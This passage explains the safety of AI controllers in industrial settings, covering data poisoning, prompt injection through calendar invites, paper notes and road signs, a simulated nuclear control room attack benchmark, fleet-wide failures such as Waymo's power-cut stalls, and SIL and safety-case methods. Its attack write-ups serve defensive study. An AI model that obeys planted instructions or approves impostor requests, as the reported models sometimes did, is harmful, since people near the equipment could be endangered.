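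Attacks that work in the laboratory do not always work on commercial products. Researchers tried published attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition systems, according to a daily.dev summary of work presented at a 2025 security conference. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function, but the results did not generalise. One reason was that the commercial systems store the locations where they have detected signs.

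### Corrupted training data

A controller can be dangerous from its first day if someone has tampered with the data engineers used to build it. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) considers controllers designed from stored measurements of a process. An attacker who alters those measurements can make the controller destabilise the equipment, even without knowing which design method the engineers will use. The altered measurements are hard to detect because they remain consistent with one another, as if they came from a real but slightly different machine.

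Suppose false records make a tank's inlet valve appear to pass half as much liquid as it really does. A controller designed using those records would open the valve about twice as far as it should. If the level readings were also delayed, each correction could overshoot by more than the last until the tank overflowed.

The tampering may have happened months earlier, on a computer far from the plant. Once the controller is running, it uses its own valid credentials and sends commands in the normal way, so a network monitor has nothing unusual to detect.

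Engineers can defend against this by keeping provenance records, which show where the data came from and who has changed them. *SoK: How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) recommends provenance controls along with checks on models and software from outside suppliers. Provenance records can reveal that someone edited a file, but not that a sensor's readings were already false when the plant first recorded them.

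Testing the finished controller also helps. Yokogawa tested its model for Yokkaichi against a year of past plant data before letting it move any valves. Such a test is unreliable if the data has been altered, and an attacker who altered the training data might have altered the test data too. Testing could also miss a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen.

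### Instructions in documents and messages

Prompt injection means placing text or images in an AI's input so that the AI treats them as instructions. Language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data in the same form and cannot reliably tell them apart. A PID loop is not vulnerable to prompt injection because it takes only numbers as input.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used prompt injection to control household equipment by placing instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user later asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, the instructions could make it open the windows or switch on the boiler. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, in a controlled setting. A firewall would have been unlikely to block the attack, because the invitation came through an ordinary calendar service and the command to the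 boiler came from the resident's own assistant.

Google responded by adding software that detects injected instructions and by asking users to confirm sensitive actions more often. Nassi and colleagues had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, and estimated that defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Detection software can still miss unfamiliar attacks, and confirmation requests don't protect users who approve them without reading.

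*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 such attacks on agents based on 13 models. The 41 scenarios included home automation, coding and office work. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, a successful attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's reply to the user.

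Even a 0.5% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying, because 200 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. But the competitors could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, and all are now at least a generation old.

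An agent at an industrial site would read maintenance notes, manuals and suppliers' notices, any of which could carry an attack. Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical example from a power grid, in which someone corrupts a document that an AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that appears to follow procedure, and a hurried operator accepts it. The action strains neighbouring parts of the grid, and other software reuses the bad information.

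Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what the assistant can change and which systems it can reach, and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. These limits reduce the damage from a successful deception even if no one detects it. A deceived assistant can still recommend an unsafe action, so someone has to notice that the action is unsafe.

### Signs and notes in a robot's view

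Instructions can also reach an AI through its camera. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table with toy fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, and asked three vision-language models to plan a robot arm's next move. A paper note on the table was meant to change the plan. This worked in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never had this effect. No arm moved during these trials, so they measured bad plans rather than accidents.

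The models detected the conflict between the note and their orders, and their explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks. Notes that claimed authority worked best, succeeding in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, while notes that looked like ordinary labels always failed. A more explicit sorting rule made the models easier to mislead, apparently because the notes could then replace that rule.

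Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene prevented 75% to 100% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. Asking the model to check its plan in a separate conversation prevented 85% to 100%. Covering all text in the image before the model received it stopped every attack, but it also makes the robot of little use for tasks that require reading, such as sorting medicines or finding a warehouse shelf.

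The AI may also miss a genuine warning. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm told to put a toy in a box. A handwritten notice warned that the toy's paint was still wet, but the GPT-4o agent planned to move it anyway. In another test, the agent refused a legitimate request because of irrelevant words in a nearby artwork. The researchers' own software handled both cases correctly by judging whether the text was relevant to the task, but two demonstrations are little evidence that it would work reliably as a safety function.

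The signs in Burbano and colleagues' experiments had more dangerous effects. They placed an obstacle in front of a robotic vehicle, so the right decision was to stop. With no sign present, GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in about 4% of cases. The rate rose to 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For a second model, InternVL, it rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the obstacle and 42% with the sign beside it. The researchers scored decisions on photographs from the vehicle's camera, so these are not collision rates. In one explanation, GPT-4o listed a collision as a possible result of moving forward, then used the sign as evidence that it was safe.

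The researchers also tested a complete control loop in a flight simulator, where a drone had to choose between a clear roof and a debris-covered one for an emergency landing. It always chose the clear roof until they added a sign to the other. The drone then went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

An attacker can deceive the AI with a sign, without breaking into a network. The AI could accept instructions only from people it can identify, which might work in a home, but on a public road a vehicle sometimes has to obey a stranger directing traffic around roadworks. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the AI has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and its task. GPT-4o got that judgement wrong, which is a reason to give the vehicle a separate obstacle sensor that can stop it whatever the AI decides.

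### A simulated nuclear control room

Most tests of prompt injection involve a single AI and a single message. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a team of five language model agents in a simulated nuclear control room. The agents acted as a senior operator, reactor operator, turbine operator, field operator and safety adviser, and the same model played all five roles in each run.

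The attacker could only send messages, posing for example as a regulator, a manager or a supplier. A session had up to ten turns, and the attacker received a summary of the effects after each one. Fixed code classified every action the agents requested, and the riskier ones needed approval from a simple program that stood in for a human supervisor. The attack succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions, which the simulator determined from the state of the plant rather than by using another language model as a judge.

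Lee and colleagues recorded 149 hostile sessions and replayed the same messages to four models. The table shows the share of sessions in which the plant lost a safety function, overall and for four types of attack.

| Model | All sessions | False authority | Gradual escalation | False urgency | Use of hidden system information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 16.1% | 12.2% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
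| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.4% | 22.6% | 4.9% | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.4% | 6.5% | 12.2% | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | 12.9% | 7.3% | 16.7% | 10.3% |

The four models have similar overall rates, but they failed in different sessions. At least one model failed in a third of the sessions (50 of 149), and there was no session in which all four failed. Each type of attack covers only 29 to 48 sessions, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

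This suggests a defence in which several different models must all approve an action. Such a panel would have blocked all 50 successful attacks, but Lee and colleagues call this an upper limit. The recorded attackers were not trying to persuade a panel, and a real attacker could adapt to one. A panel would also cost more and respond more slowly, and in an emergency, disagreement among the models could delay an action the plant needs.

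Guardrails gave less consistent protection. In separate tests with newly generated attacks, Lee and colleagues switched on ten additional safeguards, including checks on who sent a message and a rule that two agents must agree on important actions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4-mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each side of the comparison had fewer than 300 sessions, so that small rise could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude only that the guardrails did not help Claude Haiku.

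The two models differed most in normal plant conditions with all the guardrails and the safety adviser active, where attacks succeeded in 1.4% of sessions with GPT-5.4-mini and 43.1% with Claude Haiku. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails could check formal requests but missed harmful decisions that Claude Haiku expressed in ordinary prose. When Claude Haiku served as the safety adviser, it also approved many requests from impostors that GPT-5.4-mini vetoed. A plant that replaced the model behind its agents would therefore need to test its guardrails again, even if their code had not changed.

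These percentages don't estimate the risk at a real nuclear plant. The simulator represents the plant in simplified text and does not reproduce reactor physics. The replayed attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers had developed some of them against one model, so an attacker who adapted to each model might do better. Each model ran with only one random seed. Claude Haiku did better than GPT-5.4-mini against the replayed attacks but worse against the new ones, so how the two models rank depends on which attacks are used.

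## What happens when many automated systems react at once?

Controllers that are each acceptable alone can be dangerous together if they all act at the same moment. In two recent incidents, many systems reacted at once, though most of the equipment worked as its designers had intended. In July 2024, data centres in Virginia switched to backup power after a series of brief voltage dips, which cut demand on the grid by about 1,500 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's driverless cars to send so many requests for remote help that some waited in the road and blocked traffic.

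### Why failures coincide

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several machines or protections at once. Suppose a company has two tanks, and each tank's AI controller makes a dangerous error on one day in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both tanks are in danger on the same day about once in a million days. If both controllers run the same software and the errors come from something they share, such as training that didn't include a cold spell, both tanks could be in danger together once in 1,000 days.

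Systems that run the same software share its defects. The defect behind the Cruise crash was in every copy of the company's driverless software. Cars usually encounter rare situations one at a time, so a defect like this tends to cause separate accidents. But when one event puts every car in the same situation, the whole fleet can fail at once.

A shared update can install a new fault on every machine overnight, and a failed cloud service can stop every machine that relies on it. Thapa and colleagues warn in *SoK*, their review of AI in critical infrastructure, that shared models, cloud providers and update channels can expose otherwise unconnected organisations to the same risks.

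Machines can also act at the same time because they follow the same signal. Suppose 100,000 home car chargers, each drawing 7 kW, wait for the electricity price to fall at midnight. Each owner saves money, but demand on the grid jumps by 700 MW at once.

Controllers may also react to each other. Suppose two AI controllers fill the same tank through separate valves, and the level is 0.1 m too low. If each adds enough liquid to correct the whole error, the level ends up 0.1 m too high.

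### The Virginia data centres

Conventional protection settings, not AI, caused the Virginia event. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reconstructs the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230 kV line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. The line's protection cut the power, then automatically tried to reconnect it, because many short circuits clear by themselves. This one was permanent, so every attempt caused another, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

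Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over during such dips. Many return to grid power within moments, but some sites also counted the dips. These sites typically switched to backup power after three dips within a minute and stayed on it until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid for hours.

Repeated attempts to reconnect the line were normal practice, and so was disconnecting the data centres from an unstable supply. Together, these responses caused a sudden loss of demand. Frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz, and voltage reached 7% above normal before operators brought it down. NERC found no serious risk to the grid on this occasion, but noted that planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large generator, not of so much demand.

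A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, after a wire came loose on another 230 kV line in Virginia. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, their switch raised the voltage, and the high voltage made another 1,099 MW of data centres disconnect. PJM's preliminary total is about 3,800 MW, which is slightly less than the two figures added together and nearly 4% of its demand at the time.

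*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reported a peak frequency of 60.092 Hz. PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. A PJM official said the data centres were disconnecting too early, since the grid's protection had removed the fault correctly. For a data centre, though, switching to batteries has almost no downside, while losing power to its computers is very damaging.

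### How fast does the frequency change?

The danger depends on the size of the grid as well as the size of the loss. Large generators on a grid spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency. When demand suddenly drops, the generators still receive the same mechanical power for a moment, so the surplus speeds them up. The frequency initially changes at a rate of

ΔP × f / (2 × H × S).

ΔP is the sudden imbalance between supply and demand, and f is the normal frequency. S is the total rated capacity of the running generators. H, the inertia constant, is the energy stored in their spinning parts divided by that capacity. If H is 4 seconds, the stored energy could supply the generators' full output for 4 seconds. The 2 appears because the energy of a spinning machine is proportional to the square of its speed, so a 1% rise in speed takes about 2% more energy.

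Here is the result of losing 1,500 MW of demand on two illustrative grids, both with f = 60 Hz and H = 4 s:

- On a 100 GW grid, 1,500 × 60 / (2 × 4 × 100,000) is about 0.11 Hz per second.
- On a 10 GW grid, 1,500 × 60 / (2 × 4 × 10,000) is about 1.1 Hz per second.

If nothing slowed the rise, the frequency would reach 61 Hz in about nine seconds on the large grid and in less than one second on the small one. Generators have automatic controls that reduce their power, but these need time to act.

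The formula gives only the initial rate, so its result can't be compared directly with the peaks measured in Virginia. Those peaks were low partly because Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a group of linked grids much larger than 100 GW. During the 2026 event, power flow from PJM to neighbouring grids rose by about 3,200 MW in half a minute. An isolated island grid could not export the surplus.

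### What NERC did next

In 2025, NERC counted two occasions when data centres had cut demand by more than 1 GW, and many smaller cuts. It issued a first alert that September and a stronger one in May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that some data centres' demand had dropped or swung within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. The May alert set out seven actions for grid companies. The companies had to answer 33 questions about these actions but faced no penalty for failing to carry them out, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

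On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). The draft standards passed their final ballot by mid-October. They would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

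Wharton said in August that NERC's first standards would cover connection requirements and the data that planners need to model these sites. They would not include a ride-through requirement, which sets how severe a disturbance a data centre must stay connected through. NERC expects to add that in 2027, so its first standards would not by themselves prevent a repeat of the Virginia events. Texas has had its own ride-through rules since August 2026.

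### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog.

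The fleet coped for several hours. Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that the first lights failed at about noon, but that requests began to greatly exceed their usual number only at about 5 pm. A backlog can appear this late because it grows only when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. In an invented example, remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They keep up when 19 arrive each minute, but when 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute and 300 cars are waiting after an hour. A car that joins the queue then waits 15 minutes.

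Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, it counted 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some accounts misreport the 1,593 stops as cars. Ordinary congestion, rather than dark traffic lights, caused some of the stops. In more than 96% of all the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

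Those percentages understate the effects on the city. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Seven of the incidents blocked public transport.

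Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The same power cut had increased emergency calls to the city by about 40%, so dispatchers had to deal with the cars when they were already busier than usual. SFMTA says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, but that the risk grows with the size of the fleet.

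Some cars were also blocking other robotaxis, according to an article from Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark traffic lights spike. It can also mark a whole area as having a power cut. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager said cars notified of the power cut don't need to contact remote staff at dark junctions. The company also said it had given hotline staff more training, but it would not tell city officials how many remote workers it has per car.

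### A robotaxi outage in Wuhan

A similar fleet failure happened in China three months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", Reuters (2026) reported. Some passengers were stranded for hours. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026).

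The fault may have been in a cloud system the cars shared, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report. It also describes a passenger whose emergency calls from the car kept getting cut off and who phoned customer service more than 20 times before getting through. Neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and resumed after an industry-wide safety review. Apollo Go was reportedly taking passengers in parts of Wuhan again by August.

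When one car can't process a situation, stopping is often the safest thing it can do. But when 100 cars stop on the same evening, they become obstacles for everyone else, and the people who could help have to deal with all of them at once.

### Remedies and their costs

Engineers can make machines less alike or stop them from acting at the same moment. In the POWER Magazine opinion article *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues for better coordination. Data-centre designers copied designs from site to site, so thousands of nearly identical devices disconnect together. Savalia wants owners to coordinate their settings with the grid's reconnection attempts and abandon the counting schemes that keep sites off the grid for hours. These changes would let disturbances reach further into the buildings. Some equipment would need new software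 or a redesign that takes years, and some existing sites could not make the changes.

For AI controllers, diversity could mean using different models. In the simulated nuclear control room, no recorded attack defeated all four language models. But models from different developers may still share training data, cloud providers or types of sensor. The owner also has to test and maintain every model, and each one gains operating experience more slowly than a single shared model would.

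Staggered updates limit how many machines receive a new fault before anyone notices it. Suppose a fault appears once in 1,000 car-days. Ten cars running the update for a week have a 7% chance of revealing it, whereas 800 cars have a 55% chance on the first day. A trial therefore has to be large or long to find rare faults, and meanwhile the other cars keep any defects the update was meant to fix. Even a long trial can miss problems that depend on the size of the fleet. Waymo's confirmation requests, for example, had worked well in smaller power cuts.

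Random delays suit actions that aren't urgent. If each of the 100,000 chargers started at a random time in the 30 minutes after midnight, demand would rise by about 23 MW a minute instead of 700 MW at once. Each car would lose up to half an hour of cheap charging. A safety trip can't be delayed like this, because a tank filled to 3.95 m would overflow in about 30 seconds at full inflow.

Grid operators can also limit how quickly large users change their demand. NERC recommends agreeing on limits for reconnection, because a large block of demand returning at once can unbalance the grid again. Under such limits, data centres would have to run on backup power for longer. A robotaxi company could limit the number of cars in an area to what its remote staff could handle in a power cut, but it would then carry fewer passengers on ordinary days.

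Central coordination can create a new shared cause of failure. Waymo's power-cut message reduces the load on remote staff, but a false message could reach every car in the area at once. Each car would still need to check with its own cameras that the traffic light ahead was dark.

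## How do engineers decide that a controller is safe enough?

Engineers assume that any controller will sometimes fail. They work out how its failures could hurt people and how often, then add independent protection until the remaining risk falls below a preset limit. This method works for an AI controller as long as conventional equipment provides the protection, but it works poorly when the protection is itself learned software, because engineers have no accepted way to show how often such software fails.

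The plant's owner usually sets the limit, guided by law and industry practice, and makes it stricter when more people are at risk. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical tank will tolerate one overflow in 10,000 years. At that rate, about one in 10,000 such tanks would overflow each year.

### Finding the hazards

Process plants commonly use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of engineers and operators goes through the design piece by piece. They combine a quantity such as flow or level with guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late", and ask what could cause each deviation, what would follow and what would stop it. Part of the result for the tank might look like this:

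| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inflow | AI controller opens the valve too far | Overflow within minutes | High-level alarm, safety trip |
| No inflow | AI controller holds the valve shut | Tank runs dry, pump downstream overheats | Low-level alarm |
| Reverse flow | Pressure in the supply pipe drops | Hazardous liquid runs back into the supply | Non-return valve |
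| Late correction | Level readings arrive late | Level swings around the setpoint | High-level alarm, safety trip |

HAZOP teams look for departures from the intended operation, but some accidents happen while everything works as intended. The Virginia data centres switched to backup power exactly as their designers had planned. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, suits such cases better because it starts from commands instead of faults. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they then consider four ways it could be dangerous. For "open the inlet valve", these are:

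- The controller doesn't give the command when the tank needs it.
- The controller gives it when the level is already high.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, for example before someone has closed a drain.
- The controller keeps the valve open for too long, or closes it too soon.

The analysts then look for reasons a controller might do each of these things. It may have an old reading, or a second controller may be filling the same tank. In the second case both controllers could be working correctly, so a search for broken parts would find nothing.

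Analysts who applied the same method to Cruise's car would find that pulling over is dangerous while a person is under the car. They would then require the car to stay still after a collision until it has accounted for everyone nearby. The result depends on how much of the world the analysts include in their diagram. In a diagram of a single Virginia data centre that left out the grid, switching to backup power would look harmless.

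Both methods rely on people's imagination, and neither can prove that the list of hazards is complete. Engineers can adapt them to AI by starting from faults they already know. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a learned model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. It treats the model as a sensor and starts with the usual ways a sensor fails: its output goes out of range, has a constant error, sticks at one value or oscillates. It then adds two concerns specific to AI: the quality of the training data and whether that data still matches the battery years later. The most serious hazard arises when the estimate is too low, because the car may then overcharge the battery and release gas into the passenger compartment.

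### Counting layers of protection

STPA gives engineers a list of requirements but no probabilities. To find out how much protection a hazard needs, they often use layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often the initial fault happens, then multiply by the probability that each layer fails to stop it. For the tank,

overflows per year = controller faults per year × probability that the alarm response fails × probability that the trip fails.

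Engineers count a protective layer only if they can test it, it could prevent the overflow by itself, and it doesn't depend on the failed controller or on another layer.

Suppose the AI controller has a fault that would overflow the tank 0.5 times a year. A high-level alarm then alerts an operator, who fails to stop the overflow 1 time in 10, a figure engineers often assume if the operator has enough time to act. The safety trip is therefore needed 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 times a year. To keep overflows to 0.0001 a year, the trip's probability of failure must be at most 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002.

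The safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade based on this number. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades a function that acts no more than about once a year, such as the tank's trip, by its average probability of failure on demand. It grades a function that acts more often or works continuously by its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
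|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A safety integrity level (SIL) describes a complete safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. A vendor who advertises a "SIL 2 controller" means the device is suitable for use in a SIL 2 function, but a poor valve could still make that function fail too often.

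The tank's trip has to meet SIL 2, and more precisely the limit of 0.002, since a trip that failed 9 times in 1,000 would also be SIL 2. A less reliable AI makes the requirement stricter, and so does an AI that takes the alarm down with it:

| AI controller | Faults per year | Alarm response fails | Trip needed per year | Trip may fail at most | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 0.05 | 2 in 1,000 | 2 |
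| Fails ten times as often | 5 | 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 2 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Disables the alarm when it fails | 0.5 | Always | 0.5 | 2 in 10,000 | 3 |

An AI could disable the alarm if the alarm relied on level readings that the AI had processed, or if the same AI decided which alarms to show the operator. If only 1 in 10 of the AI's faults disabled the alarm, the operator would fail to respond 19% of the time instead of 10%. The trip could then be allowed to fail only about 1 time in 1,000, which is the strictest end of SIL 2. If every AI fault disabled both the alarm and the trip, the tank would have no protection and would overflow once every two years.

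This calculation covers only one cause of overflow. A stuck valve or a maintenance mistake could also overflow the tank. The limit of one overflow in 10,000 years applies to all causes combined, so a full analysis would allow the AI fewer failures.

The owner also can't leave out the trip just because the AI has a good record. IEC 61511, which applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants, says designers must assume that ordinary controls will fail dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years, unless they build the controls to the standard's own requirements. Even at that rate, the tank would need a trip that failed no more than about 1 time in 90.

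### Checking the trip itself

A trip can fail without anyone noticing, because it does nothing until the level gets too high. Engineers therefore test it at fixed intervals. A hidden failure begins, on average, halfway between two tests, so the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

dangerous failures per year × years between tests / 2.

If the tank's trip develops one such failure every 100 years and engineers test it once a year, the result is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005. This is within SIL 2 but above the tank's limit of 0.002. Testing every four months lowers it to about 0.0017, which meets the limit.

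A target of 2 in 10,000 is much harder to meet. Engineers would have to test a single trip every two weeks. IEC 61511 also normally requires a SIL 3 trip to keep working after one hardware fault, so the owner would probably install a second set of sensors and valves. If 1 failure in 10 disabled both sets, for example because the same dirt blocked both sensors, testing every four months would give a failure probability of about 1.7 in 10,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared failures. An AI controller that fails ten times as often can therefore double the protective equipment a plant needs, and the owner has to weigh the cost of that equipment against the energy the AI controller saves.

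### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, based on these results, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, for example that the tank will overflow at most once in 10,000 years while this version of the AI controls the inflow. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. Test records might support the claim about the trip, and wiring diagrams might show that no fault in the AI can affect the alarm. The claim about the AI's fault rate would probably have the weakest evidence.

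A good safety case also states what would make it invalid. The tank's owner would have to revise the case after retraining the AI, storing a different liquid or finding that operators ignored the alarm more than 1 time in 10.

The danger is that people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. A long record without accidents is useful evidence, but engineers can calculate how much it proves, and it often proves very little about rare failures.

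### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a controller fails at random, with a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), which is about 5% when λT is 3. After T hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T. If the rate were higher, the controller would run that long without a failure less than 5% of the time.

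The AI at Yokkaichi controlled its valves for 35 days (840 hours) in early 2022 without a manual takeover. If that means it had no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/840 per hour, or about 31 failures a year. The true rate may well be far lower, but 35 days is too short to show it. Four years without a failure would lower the limit to 0.75 a year, still above the 0.5 a year assumed for the tank. Demonstrating 0.5 a year would take six years without a failure. One failure during the test would raise the limit to about 4.7/T, where T is the length of the test, so the test would have to run more than 50% longer to demonstrate the same rate.

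Testing can't realistically demonstrate the failure rates that the higher SILs require. For a function that works continuously, SIL 3 allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Showing this would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years. A thousand identical controllers could run for that many hours in about three and a half years, but only if their conditions varied enough for them to count as separate tests.

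For a function that acts only on demand, engineers count demands instead of hours. Showing that a trip fails at most 2 times in 1,000 demands takes about 1,500 realistic demands without a failure, and showing that it fails at most 2 times in 10,000 takes about 15,000. Engineers usually combine failure rates that manufacturers and plants have recorded for large numbers of similar sensors, relays and valves, rather than test the whole trip this many times.

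The 3/T rule also depends on several assumptions:

- Failures happen independently, at a rate that doesn't change over time.
- The conditions during the test match those in future use.
- The software stays the same, so retraining the AI starts the count again.
- Someone notices every failure, including those that an operator or interlock corrects before they do any damage.

The last assumption is hard to check at Yokkaichi because the companies haven't published how often fixed limits blocked the AI's commands. Simulation can quickly add thousands of hours, but they count as evidence only if the simulator reproduces the conditions in which the controller would fail.

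### Why learned software fits badly

A valve wears out at an unpredictable time, so it makes sense to give it a failure rate. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails whenever it meets conditions that it handles wrongly. Engineers call this a systematic failure. The software's failure rate is the rate at which those conditions occur. If the AI controlling a tank mishandles cold weather, engineers might see no failures in a summer test and one a day in a January test.

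For this reason, functional-safety standards require conventional software to follow a development process that becomes stricter at higher SILs, rather than to have a measured failure rate. Engineers write down everything the program has to do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test that code. For the tank, one requirement might be to close the inlet valve whenever the level passes 3.8 m, and a reviewer can find the line of code that does this.

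ISO and IEC, the international bodies that publish many of these standards, explained in a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety (TR 5469) why this process fails for machine learning. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has the same text. The main difficulty is that training data replaces the written specification. The network learned how to respond at 3.8 m from thousands of examples, so there is no individual statement to trace or check.

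The second difficulty is that engineers can't fix a neural network's hazards one at a time, because retraining it to handle a stuck valve may also change its response to a cold spell. In a conventional program, they usually design protections that don't interfere with each other and test each one separately.

Ordinary software tests also show less about a neural network than about a conventional program. Engineers often check that their tests have run every branch of a program, because each branch handles a recognisable situation. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic for every input, so a single test can run all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it will behave in other situations.

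Finally, an AI that keeps learning during operation keeps changing, which invalidates earlier test evidence. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critique of TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) called it "an open question" how to verify and validate machine learning in safety-critical systems.

### How TR 5469 classifies uses of AI

Until recently, functional-safety standards hardly dealt with AI, and some prohibited it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force, recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. TR 5469 gives engineers a way to decide case by case, but it is a technical report, so its guidance is not binding. Its example scheme sorts each use of AI by how directly it affects a safety function.

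| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make automatic decisions | Neural network decides when to close the shut-off valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, can't make automatic decisions | Neural network checks the trip's sensor for drift |
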